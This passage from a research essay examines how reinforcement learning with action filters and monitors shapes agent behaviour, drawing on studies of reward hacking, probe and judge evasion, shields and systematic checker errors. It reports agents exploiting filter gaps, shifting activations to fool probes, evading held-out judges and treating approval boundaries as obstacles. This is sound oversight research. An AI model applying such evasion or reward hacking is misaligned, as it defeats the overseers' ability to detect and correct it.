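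For tool calls, "edge" has no meaning until someone defines which calls are close to each other. Krasowski and colleagues note that it may be impossible to define a distance between discrete actions. A developer could instead specify which calls count as neighbors, so that an allowed call is on the edge if it has a blocked neighbor. The argument then works as before, but how much it proves depends on the definition. If all calls are neighbors, every allowed call is on the edge and the conclusion is trivial. Sankar and colleagues' repair software treats an allowed call as near a blocked one if the allowed call preserves the user's intent, which could make B a neighbor of A.

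If calls that share a harmful effect count as neighbors, A′ is a neighbor of A, while B has no blocked neighbor and forms a separate peak. The third condition for nearest-unblocked behavior is met if A′ scores higher than B.

### What the trained policy proposes

Trainers often subtract a charge for KL divergence, so that the policy does not drift too far from the original model. They then maximize

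E[R] − β D(q‖p),

where p is the original distribution, q the trained one, R the reward and β the price of moving away from p. The best possible policy is

q(a) = p(a) exp(R(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets p as a prior belief and exp(R/β) as the evidence that updates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that covers an agent's whole sequence of actions. If q* is the distribution in the formula, the quantity to maximize equals β log Z − β D(q‖q*). The first term doesn't depend on q and a divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at q = q*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) cautions that GRPO and similar algorithms only approximate this objective.

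In the four-action example, if a block earns a reward of 0 and, as assumed earlier, A′ is worth −10 to the user, the formula gives these results.

| β | A | A′ | B | C | Average reward | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 40% | 28% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 12% | 5% | 66% | 17% | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 2% | 14% | 80% | 5% | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.04% | 38% | 62% | 0.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 |
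| 0.5 | under 0.01% | 88% | 12% | under 0.01% | 9.2 | −8.0 |

The odds of A′ against B are 0.05 × exp(2.5/β). A′ becomes more likely than B once β drops below about 0.83, and it approaches certainty as β approaches zero. Light training helps the user, as a few draws of best-of-n do, but heavy training does serious damage. Neither the reward nor the filter's log would show this. At β = 1, the filter blocks only 0.04% of proposals, down from 30%, so the agent appears to have learned to behave.

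Changing the setup at β = 1 shows what affects the result.

| Setup | Episodes that end in A′ |
|---|---|
| A block ends the episode with no reward | 38% |
| A block costs 10 points | 38% |
| The filter runs B in place of A, and the trainer credits A | 26% |
| The agent continues after a block and initially avoids the exposure | 29% |
| The agent continues after a block and initially avoids only the blocked route | 83% |
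| B scores 9.8 instead of 7 | 4% |

A harsher penalty for blocks makes no visible difference because A has already almost vanished. The two agents that continue are from the replanning example, and the gap between them shows how strongly training amplifies a habit the model already has. Making the safe alternative more attractive works best. With B at 9.8, further training makes A′ less common.

### The limit set by exploration

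The formula assumes that training finds the best policy. At β = 0.1, it makes A′ nearly certain even if the original probability of A′ was one in a million, but A′ may never come up in a real training run.

Wong and colleagues trained their coding agent for 400 steps, with 16 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, or 102,400 attempts in total. An action with a probability of 2%, such as A′, has a 28% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁶) of appearing at least once in a group of 16 attempts. An action with a probability of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in the whole run.

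A model rarely learns a behavior from a single appearance in training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key, usually works, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will open it. Before training, they calculated how many groups of attempts should contain at least one that switches tools and wins. A group in which all attempts earn the same reward provides no learning signal, because every advantage is zero. Across 400 runs, the model had a one in ten chance of learning to switch with about 10 expected successful groups, an even chance with 35 and a nine in ten chance with 80.

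If those odds held in a training run like Wong and colleagues', and every problem had the same gap, A′ would reach 35 groups within eight steps. An action would need an original probability of about one in 2,900 to reach 35 groups over the whole run. An action with an original probability of one in a million would need as many attempts as about 340 such runs provide. This is only a rough guide, since Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say the threshold is specific to their puzzles and training recipe, and their largest model had 85 million parameters.

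Training can make a rare miss rarer. When switching was too uncommon for the puzzle models to learn, training cut its already small probability by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards. A filter in the training loop could similarly reduce misses that the agent seldom proposes, provided that safe actions earn more than the average reward.

More training attempts weaken this protection. At one level of rarity, no run learned to switch with the standard number of attempts, but 15 of 20 did with four to eight times as many. Learning also spread between puzzles. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch on all nine test rules and 138 on none. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular rule during training, but its probability of switching on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general strategy of trying the other tool after a failure. An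 agent that learns from common gaps to try another route after a block might also use that strategy on gaps that never came up in training, though no one has shown this for action filters.

Evidence from larger models also suggests that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing behavior. In *What Broke & Why*, training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes similar findings and tests a more deliberate search method, which found correct answers in fewer samples than random sampling for most combinations of model and task. Developers who add such methods to find better solutions could also make the filter's rare misses more likely to appear.

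### Algorithms that ignore the filter

Some learning algorithms don't adapt to a filter. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process specifies states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. The modified-action version adds a function P(a | π, s), the probability that action a actually runs in state s under policy π. This model covers both a filter that redraws proposals and a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before deciding.

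An agent whose actions are modified can adapt by choosing actions that don't trigger the modification, or by moving to states where the modification doesn't apply, for example by disabling its off switch. Langlois and Everitt proved which algorithms give an agent an incentive to do either.

| Algorithm | How it learns | Adapts its current action | Seeks states with less intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
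| Evolution strategies | Compares the total reward of whole policies | Yes | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Values the action that ran, and expects later actions to be modified too | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Values the action that ran, but expects its own later choices to run | No | No |
| Q-learning | Values the action that ran, but expects the best later action to run | No | No |

They also trained the algorithms in a small test environment. The agent could do a task in reality or in a simulation, and in both it could earn an extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. If it chose reality, a supervisor first tested its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost three points. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw in both places and kept losing points. Empirical Sarsa chose the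 simulation, where the supervisor didn't intervene. Evolution strategies learned to avoid the flaw in the simulation and exploit it in reality. Each algorithm reached the same result in all 100 runs.

Langlois and Everitt suggest that the agents with the lowest rewards may be preferable, because their failed attempts alert the supervisor to the flaw. But ignoring modifications also has drawbacks. In another test, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank whisky because they ignored that it would make their later moves erratic. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that every action runs infinitely often in every state, which is impossible if a filter always blocks some actions.

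Whether an agent learns to adapt to a filter depends on which action the trainer records. If the trainer records the action the agent proposed instead of the one that ran, the filter becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning learns to account for it. GRPO adjusts the probability of the text the model itself produced, using the reward that followed. Langlois and Everitt didn't test language models, but by this reasoning an agent trained using GRPO with a filter in the loop will adapt to the filter.

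### Shields and the cost of filtering

Robotics and control researchers have long trained agents behind filters, mainly to prevent accidents during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) derives a filter, called a shield, from a formal safety specification and an abstract model of the environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Limiting the choice in advance rescales the probabilities of the allowed actions exactly as resampling does, but the agent keeps learning to choose among them.

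If the filter overwrites each unsafe action with the closest safe one, every replacement falls on the boundary of the safe region. Krasowski and colleagues note that the agent then explores the boundary far more than the interior. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones avoids this. In their experiments with a simulated pendulum and a quadrotor, every method kept the system safe, replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and a penalty for unsafe proposals improved training further.

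A shield can also spare the agent from learning by trial and error how to avoid dangers. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes shields once, before training, for grid worlds that contain lava or a pursuer, so the agent can concentrate on its task.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that enforcing safety with a filter need not reduce an agent's final performance, although many researchers have assumed that it does. The proof uses a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. A safe policy passes through this filter unaltered, so the best filtered policy earns at least as much reward as the best safe policy. It cannot earn more, because every filtered policy is also safe. An agent that learns the best policy behind the filter, and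 keeps the filter in use, therefore performs as well in the long run as the best agent that never acts unsafely.

The theorem assumes a perfect filter, so it does not cover filters for coding agents, which make both kinds of error. For an imperfect filter, the same reasoning shows only that training finds the best policy among those the filter allows. In the four-action example, a perfect filter would block A′ and training would settle on B, but the gap in the filter lets A′ through, which makes it the best allowed action.

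Oh and colleagues also tested imperfect filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting obstacles or walls. A filter that simulated a safe stop before approving each action had no violations in either task. Another filter, which needed less computation and relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two standard methods that used no filter. In both tasks, agents trained behind either filter matched or exceeded the final performance of those methods. The violation counts include errors from every cause, so they don't show whether training led the car toward situations that the learned filter misjudged. According to Langlois and Everitt, that happened in *Trial without Error*, where an agent learned to defeat a trained filter.

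## What experiments on training against monitors found

Experiments on language models have mostly used monitors, which score behavior for signs of misconduct, rather than filters, which block actions. The misconduct is usually reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is computed instead of doing the task properly. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalized models when a monitor found signs of reward hacking in their reasoning, the text that a model writes before it answers. The penalty reduced these signs but did not reliably stop the hacking, because models could hack without revealing it in their reasoning. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori and colleagues (2026) found that training against a monitor that sees only the output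 can also reduce signs of misconduct in the reasoning.

Wong and colleagues avoided this complication by training a model that writes no reasoning. They applied their monitors directly to its answers, which makes the setup closer to a filter that checks only an agent's actions.

### Three tasks with known loopholes

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on three tasks. Each task had a loophole, and the researchers could measure the model's use of it.

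| Task | What earns reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | The model can replace the tests that grade it |
| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer | Half a point for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis |
| Biography | Detail, factual correctness and quality | Detail counts double, so invented facts pay |

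In the coding task, a hack received the same reward as a correct solution, and neither the prompts nor any earlier fine-tuning encouraged hacking. Each setting had ten runs, with the training data in a different order each time. A coding run counted as reward hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its original level. Without a monitor, all ten runs met this definition.

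One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally as it writes). It was trained on unrelated examples of deception. The other was a judge, the much larger language model Qwen3 235B, which was given a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. In the simplest setup, a flagged answer lost 3 points, the same amount that passing the tests earned.

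Most runs with these simple penalties still ended in reward hacking. Models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, but far fewer than models trained without the loophole. Models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer problems than before training.

The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first settled on hacks that the probe already missed. Later, when hacking was common, its activations shifted so that the probe gave the same text a lower score. Wong and colleagues separated the two effects by scoring each text twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the original model's. The shift in activations lowered scores by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

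In the first stage, the model came to use a gap that existed before training, which resembles a search that finds the nearest unblocked action. In the second stage, training created a new gap. A filter that reads only an agent's commands is exposed to the first kind of evasion but not the second.

Software compared the hacks that the judge caught with those it missed, and 37 of 70 text features correlated with the judge's accuracy. Each correlation was weak, at most about 0.17, but several features associated with misses became more common during training against the judge. The model seems to have exploited many small weaknesses in the judge together.

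### Random errors leave no pattern to learn

To find out how much the pattern of a monitor's errors matters, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that are given the correct label for each answer, hack or not, but report the opposite in randomly chosen cases. The model being trained can't learn which hacks will pass, because nothing about a hack affects its chance of passing. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved performance at least as well as real monitors with equal or higher initial accuracy.

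The paper explains the result for 90% accuracy by comparing expected rewards. A hack earns 3.5 points and loses 3 if the monitor catches it, so on average it earns

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

Around the time hacking took hold, an honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time. It earned 0.5 for code that compiled, and the monitor wrongly penalized 10% of attempts, which gives

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

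Honest work therefore pays better. The same arithmetic for the other monitors, using their error rates before training, gives a less comfortable picture.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
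| Judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The simulated monitor with 90% accuracy has two advantages over the judge, because its errors are random and it catches many more hacks. The monitor with 70% accuracy is a fairer comparison because it catches about as many hacks as the judge. It also wrongly penalizes far more honest answers, so it should deter hacking less. Yet it deterred hacking at least as well, presumably because its error rates stayed fixed. In three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training, and other judges not used in training also became less accurate on the same answers. Every ten-point fall in the share of hacks caught adds 0.3 to the reward for hacking.

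A monitor can also fail without any evasion. At the probe's initial error rates, hacking already earned more reward than honest work. If a monitor with accuracy *a* makes random errors and imposes this penalty, honest attempts that succeed with probability *s* earn more reward than hacks when *a* exceeds 1 − *s*/2. At a 35% success rate, accuracy must exceed 82.5%.

### What systematic errors do to training

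*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of error for a checker that accepts or rejects answers. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on anything else about the answer. Random error rates stay constant during training, while systematic error rates change as the model learns to trigger or avoid the errors.

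The researchers started with a perfect checker for arithmetic problems, added one kind of error at a time, and trained two small models against it. Accepting a wrong answer corresponds to a miss by a filter, and rejecting a right answer to a false block.

| Error added | Counterpart for a filter | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes at rates of 20% or 50% | Random misses or false blocks | Slower, with a similar final result |
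| Rejects right answers in a common format | Systematic false blocks | Slower, as the model first learns to avoid the format |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Systematic misses | Accuracy stalls below its normal level |
| Accepts any answer that contains a chosen word | Systematic misses | Accuracy stalls or collapses, depending on the word |

When the checker accepted near misses, it approved almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from. With one chosen word, the model mostly kept calculating correctly and added the word. With another, it adopted a style of answer with made-up results, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

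The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker at first accepted very few wrong answers. In one comparison, a checker whose errors lay unevenly around the right answer caused a collapse, while a symmetric version with strictly more errors only made accuracy stall. A filter's miss rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how far a model will learn to exploit the misses.

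For random errors, a single number does predict the result fairly well. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses Youden's index J, which for a filter equals one minus the miss rate minus the false-block rate. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the reason. Suppose an allowed action earns 1 and a blocked action earns 0. If *m* is the miss rate, *f* the false-block rate, and *s* is 1 for a safe action and 0 for a harmful one, the average reward is

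*m* + (1 − *m* − *f*)*s*.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant *m* and leaves the reward difference between safe and harmful actions, multiplied by J. If J is positive, the model still learns to choose safe actions, but more slowly. If J is zero, it learns nothing about safety, and if J is negative, it learns to choose harmful actions.

Anthropic first reported that auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones, which gives a J (one minus the two error rates) of about 0.83. If those errors were random, training on the verdicts would work almost as well as training on correct labels. But on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it reviewed and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones, for a J of about −0.02. An agent trained on those verdicts would learn nothing about safety from them,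 even if the errors were random.

The theory has exceptions. Among the results Gupta and Joshi collect, one model scored 72% on a mathematics test even though the trainers had flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 76% without flips. A different model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J is still 0.4 at that rate.

Models also don't exploit every systematic error. Faulty tests in one programming benchmark raised the training reward by 8.37 points without affecting accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrongly accepted answers did not grow over 800 steps. A planted error that yielded a reward only half the time also went unused. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model exploits an error only if it can trigger the error often enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

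Auto mode's mistakes about consent only partly meet that condition, because the agent doesn't write the user's messages. The agent could still learn to take destructive steps whenever a message sounds like approval.

Retraining a judge on the errors a model has found helps, but leaves other errors. In one experiment in the survey, a judge's errors led to eight collapses across two sets of problems, and a judge retrained on known errors prevented all eight. A fresh search then found new errors, which passed between 8.75% and 31% of the time. In other experiments, trainers replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker every ten steps turned a permanent stall into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the model continued to produce the trigger.

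### Penalties and screening

A monitor can also fail because its penalty is too small. In the coding task, with half the usual penalty, a hack that the monitor always catches still earns 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points. An honest attempt with a 35% success rate earns 1.55 on average, so hacking earns more even if the model doesn't evade the monitor. This fits Wong and colleagues' observation that light penalties did not reduce hacking at all.

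The experiments varied the size of the penalty, the threshold for flagging an answer, and whether the penalty was fixed or proportional to the monitor's score. The strength of the monitor's signal was measured as the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward, over the first 20 training steps. A stronger signal went with less hacking (r = −0.65). For probes, it also went with a larger shift in the activations, but this relationship was weak (r = −0.24, negative because the shift lowers the probe's score). Signal strength accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking but only 6% of the variation in the shift (the squares of the correlations).

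Very strong signals caused a different failure. With a double, proportional penalty, 40% of runs degenerated into useless answers. Nearly every real attempt lost points, while answers that made no attempt drew almost no penalty, so they scored above their group's average and training reinforced them. In the report example, the equivalent failure is an agent that learns never to deliver anything.

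Screening, which drops flagged answers instead of penalizing them, eliminated the shift in activations for probes. A small example suggests why. Suppose two answers both compile but fail the tests, and the probe flags one of them. With a penalty, their rewards are −2.5 and 0.5, so the unflagged answer gets an advantage of +1.5 only because its probe score is lower. With screening, the unflagged answer is the only one left, so it gets no advantage.

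Hacks that the probe missed stayed in the data and earned full reward, so the model kept exploiting the probe's existing errors. Screening brought no benefit when the monitor was a judge.

Hacking still took hold in four of ten runs even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every hack. They counted an answer as a hack only if the replaced tests passed and the solution was wrong. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the data, as did failed attempts to replace the tests. The model therefore received no penalty that could teach it not to replace the tests. An action filter has a similar weakness in training if it blocks a harmful action but allows failed or partial versions of it.

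False flags can also weaken a monitor. In one run, a probe with a low threshold initially flagged about 60% of answers, but the model never learned to hack, so all of these flags were false. Over 400 steps, the model's activations shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing. The share of hacks it caught in a separate set fell from 89% to 48%. The probe would therefore have missed about half of any later hacks, even though the run looked like a complete success from the outside.

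### What improved the results

Easier problems reduced hacking with and without a monitor. The model initially solved 20% of the standard problems, and every unmonitored run hacked. On an easier set, of which it solved 49%, 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training hardly changed this. According to the formula above, the accuracy a random-error monitor needs also falls, from 90% to about 75%, as the success rate rises from 20% to 49%.

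Stronger judges also helped. GLM 5.1 is a more capable model than Qwen3 235B, but the two judges had almost the same accuracy before training (85% and 86%). Models trained against GLM 5.1 then solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring made Qwen3 235B more accurate by the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate.

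A probe trained on hacks from three earlier coding runs suppressed hacking well. When Wong and colleagues repeated those three runs with this probe, the activations did not shift. When they changed the order of the data, the activations shifted by 0.32, although the probe still suppressed hacking.

*hacktrace* (2026) reports a similar contrast between monitors for Qwen3-8B, trained on programming problems with visible tests. One monitor scored answers by their word frequencies. Its AUC was 0.96 at first, meaning that it ranked a random cheating answer above a random honest one 96% of the time. By step 240 its AUC had fallen to 0.14, so it usually ranked the honest answer higher, and 46% of passing answers in training were cheating answers. HackTrace, a detector trained on observed behavior, was not used in this run but would have caught 96% of those cheating answers.

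When HackTrace supplied the penalty, the cheating rate in later training was 0.0%, compared with 50.9% when the penalty relied on the model's self-reports. At half the penalty, however, HackTrace did worse than the self-reports. The result is a reason to doubt that models always learn to evade a monitor, though it comes from six pairs of runs and limited training.

Wong and colleagues then combined their improvements in the medical and biography tasks: a lower threshold to catch more hacks, easier problems, a stronger judge, and screening for probes.

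| Task | Monitor | Effect of the simple version on hacking | Change in hacking with improvements, compared with no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | None | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography | Probe | None | −9 points |
| Biography | Judge | None | −86.2 points |

In the medical task, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe reduced performance by 1.2 points, while the judge did not reduce it. In the biography task, the improved judge fully suppressed hacking, but the probe was less effective. It caught 68% of hacks in its test set but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking became more common. Using easier problems and screening even made the probe's results slightly worse.

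On the medical test set, the lower threshold raised the share of hacks the probe caught from 18% to 75%, but also raised the share of honest answers it flagged from 10% to 48%. Trainers can tolerate this because they lose only one sample among many when an answer is wrongly flagged. An action filter that blocked half of all harmless actions would be useless in deployment, so a developer might need a stricter threshold in training than in use.

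### How far this carries over to action filters

These monitors scored whole answers written by one small model, whereas an action filter stops single steps taken by a much larger one. The coding task's rewards make it possible to calculate how much it matters that a filter stops steps instead of penalizing them.

If a block ends the episode with no reward, a hack that the filter misses with probability *m* earns an average reward of 3.5*m*. An honest attempt earns about 1.54 if false blocks are as rare as auto mode's 0.4%. Hacking then earns more on average only if the miss rate exceeds 44%. Auto mode's miss rate of 17% is well below that threshold, but Ji and colleagues measured a miss rate of 81%, which is well above it.

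If the agent can continue after a block, as in Claude Code and Codex, it loses nothing by trying the hack first, as in the replanning example. A hack that passes scores 1.95 points more than an average honest attempt, so to discourage trying it, the trainer would have to subtract at least 1.95*m*/(1 − *m*) points for each block, where *m* is the miss rate. That is 0.4 points at a miss rate of 17% and 8.3 points at 81%. The penalty works only while the agent can't tell which hacks will pass, because an agent that has found one that always passes is never penalized.

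A filter that judges single steps returns many verdicts in a long task, so the agent learns more about the filter's limits. The filter can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. But a classifier that sees only tool calls leaves the agent less to vary than a judge that reads a whole answer.

The effect of model size is also unclear. Wong and colleagues expect larger models to be capable of more sophisticated evasion. But larger models also solve more tasks honestly, which reduces the advantage of hacking. Gao and colleagues found no increase in exploitation when a larger model wrote the responses.

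Gupta and Joshi, who searched for work published up to September 2026, write that no studies yet train models against checkers of agents' actions. Existing evidence on agents comes from audits. In one audit of 13 frontier models, the rate at which models exploited the scripts that grade tool use ranged from 0% to 22.3%. Hardening such scripts cut exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

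The closest experiments from 2026 train agents to need a filter less often. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make agents propose fewer actions with unnecessary authority, to complement permission checks. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), an agent gets the highest reward for completing a task with standard tools and the largest penalty for using a high-risk tool before trying standard ones. These rewards favor safe alternatives directly, but the experiments don't show what an agent learns from a filter's mistakes.

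*Governed Individuation* (2026) keeps a gate active while agents learn from its refusals. The agents wrote a general principle from past refusals, and the system consulted it on new kinds of task. The rate of forbidden proposals fell from 34% to 0% for a Mistral model, from 43% to 26% for a Qwen model, and from 55% to 43% for a Phi model. No forbidden effect got through the gate in any run, but this count covers only effects the gate recognizes as forbidden. It would not include cases where an agent switched to the nearest action the gate doesn't block.

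In the lava world of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, while shielded agents had only a few accidents. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) shows how a filter can also prevent learning. Its software enforced rules drawn from the agent's own behavior by removing every action except the one a rule prescribed. Because that action then had a probability of one, its log-probability was zero and the step contributed nothing to the update. This happened in between 37% and 74% of training steps. An agent whose filter leaves it only one option would act safely at that step but, for the same reason, would not learn from it to choose the safe action itself.

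## Whether keeping a filter out of training removes the pressure

A developer who worries that an agent will learn to exploit a filter can keep the filter out of training and switch it on only when the agent is in use. The argument for doing this has two premises:

1. Training adapts a model only to signals that affect the training.
2. The deployed filter's verdicts do not affect the training.

It follows that training puts no pressure on that filter.

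Keeping a filter out of training removes much of the optimization pressure against it. In reinforcement learning, the updates depend on the agent's attempts and their rewards. If the filter's verdicts change neither, the developer could swap in a different filter and training would produce the same weights. Training therefore cannot tailor the agent's behavior to one filter's particular errors. But it can still change how often the agent proposes actions that the filter happens to miss, and how hard the agent looks for another route after a block.

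The example of the agent that has to deliver a report shows how much keeping the filter out of training helps. Suppose training rewards only the task score, and the penalty for moving away from the original model has the same weight in both cases (β = 1).

| | Filter in training | Filter kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes A, which the filter blocks | 0.04% | 90% |
| Agent proposes A′, which the filter misses | 38% | 3.7% |
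| A′ runs, if a block ends the task | 38% | 3.7% |
| A′ runs, if the software draws up to three proposals | 38% | 10% |
| A′ runs, if the software draws until one passes | 38% | 38% |

Keeping the filter out of training makes A′ about ten times rarer if a block ends the task, but no rarer if the agent has unlimited retries. Training with or without the filter multiplies the odds of A′ against the safe delivery, B, by exp(2.5/β). The two kinds of training differ only in how likely they make A relative to the other actions, and resampling removes A. Keeping the filter out therefore works best with a low limit on blocks. It also lets a developer notice the problem, because the agent would run into the filter nine times out of ten.

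### Evasion that carries over to other judges

An agent that never trains against its deployed filter may still train against other checkers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI applies controls during reinforcement learning to discourage reward hacking, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. If an agent learns to evade the checkers behind such controls, it may also evade a filter with the same weaknesses.

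Wong and colleagues found signs of this in the three coding runs in which the accuracy of their judge, Qwen3 235B, fell by 43%. They scored the same answers with three other judges that had played no part in the training.

| Held-out judge | Fall in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 19% to 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33% | 14% to 51% |
| GLM 5.1 | 30% | 12% to 48% |

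The intervals are wide, but none includes zero. Wong and colleagues caution that the result may come from weak judges or poor prompting.

The falls in accuracy may also overstate the transfer, because accuracy depends on the mix of answers. Before training, Qwen3 235B was 86% accurate overall but caught only 67% of hacks. If every answer it judged were a hack, its accuracy would fall to 67% even if the hacks were no harder to catch. This can't explain the whole 43% fall, but if the reported figures are percentage points over all answers, and the held-out judges had similar error rates, the changing mix could account for more than half of each held-out judge's fall. The share of hacks each judge caught before and after training would be a better measure of evasion.

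How much evasion carries over from training depends on how often the training judge and the deployed filter miss the same harmful actions. Suppose the judge misses a third of harmful actions. The filter misses 17% overall, including 40% of the actions the judge misses and about 6% of those it catches. If training eliminates the harmful actions that the judge catches and leaves the others, the filter's miss rate rises to 40%, even though training never used the filter's verdicts. If the judge and filter made their mistakes independently, the filter's miss rate would stay at 17%. A developer can measure this overlap before training by running both systems on the same harmful actions.

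A filter built differently from the judge may make fewer of the same mistakes. When Wong and colleagues let Qwen3 235B reason before scoring, many text features that had predicted its errors became weaker predictors or stopped predicting them. Some features that became more common during training were also in text outside the code, which a filter that reads only tool calls never receives.

### Persistence learned from ordinary tasks

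A model can get better at overcoming obstacles even if it trains without a monitor. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI optimizes Codex to complete the user's task, and that this creates "pressure to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle to overcome." They give this pressure as a reason for using a separate reviewer, but they don't measure it.

The mechanism is plausible. A coding agent in training meets missing packages, failed connections and broken tests, and earns its reward by finding another way. If the reward depends only on the result, the agent is rewarded equally for getting around an accidental obstacle and one that somebody put there on purpose. Similarly, on a small scale, some of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle models learned to try the other tool after a failure, even on rules where they had never seen it work.

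OpenAI attributes both the usefulness and the unwanted actions of its long-horizon model to persistence that its earlier models lacked. This is consistent with training on long tasks teaching persistence, but the models probably differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show that the training caused it.

OpenAI's post on metagaming describes a related habit, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside the scenario it has been given. The post reports that metagaming increased across alignment evaluations, capability evaluations and games, which is hard to explain as adaptation to one monitor. It describes metagaming as harmless in itself but a prerequisite for circumventing safeguards that rely on monitoring or training. As training continues, a model may also stop expressing it clearly in its written reasoning.

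General persistence and adaptation to one filter can both end in A′, but they should leave different traces.

| Situation | General persistence | Adaptation to one filter |
|---|---|---|
| Before any block | No more misses than usual | More of that filter's misses |
| After a block | More attempts to reach the same effect | A quick move to a known miss |
| Behind a new filter with different gaps | The same persistence | Little or no advantage |
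| After a technical fault | More attempts to get around it | No change |

To tell them apart, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the filter and one without, and then test both copies behind that filter and behind one new to both. Testing the original model as well would show how persistent the copies were before this training. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trains models against checkers of agents' actions, so the half of this experiment that trains with the filter is missing.

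OpenAI's incident with the token scanner looks more like general persistence. The model worked out during the task what had triggered the block, and it didn't need earlier training against that scanner to do so.

If persistence is general, the first premise of the argument still holds, but it helps the developer less. Training did not target the deployed filter, but it strengthened the search that begins when that filter first blocks something. Training can also discourage that search. Trębacz and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its model to obey policy, and how the agent responds to a block depends on whether it learned persistence or obedience more strongly.

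### How verdicts can return

The second premise can fail without anyone deciding to train against the filter, possibly through users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. Cursor serves a version of the model to customers, turns their responses into rewards, updates the weights and runs evaluations before releasing the result. It can release a new version every five hours. For Composer 1.5, tests on users showed a 2.28% increase in edits that stayed in the code and a 3.13% decrease in dissatisfied follow-up messages.

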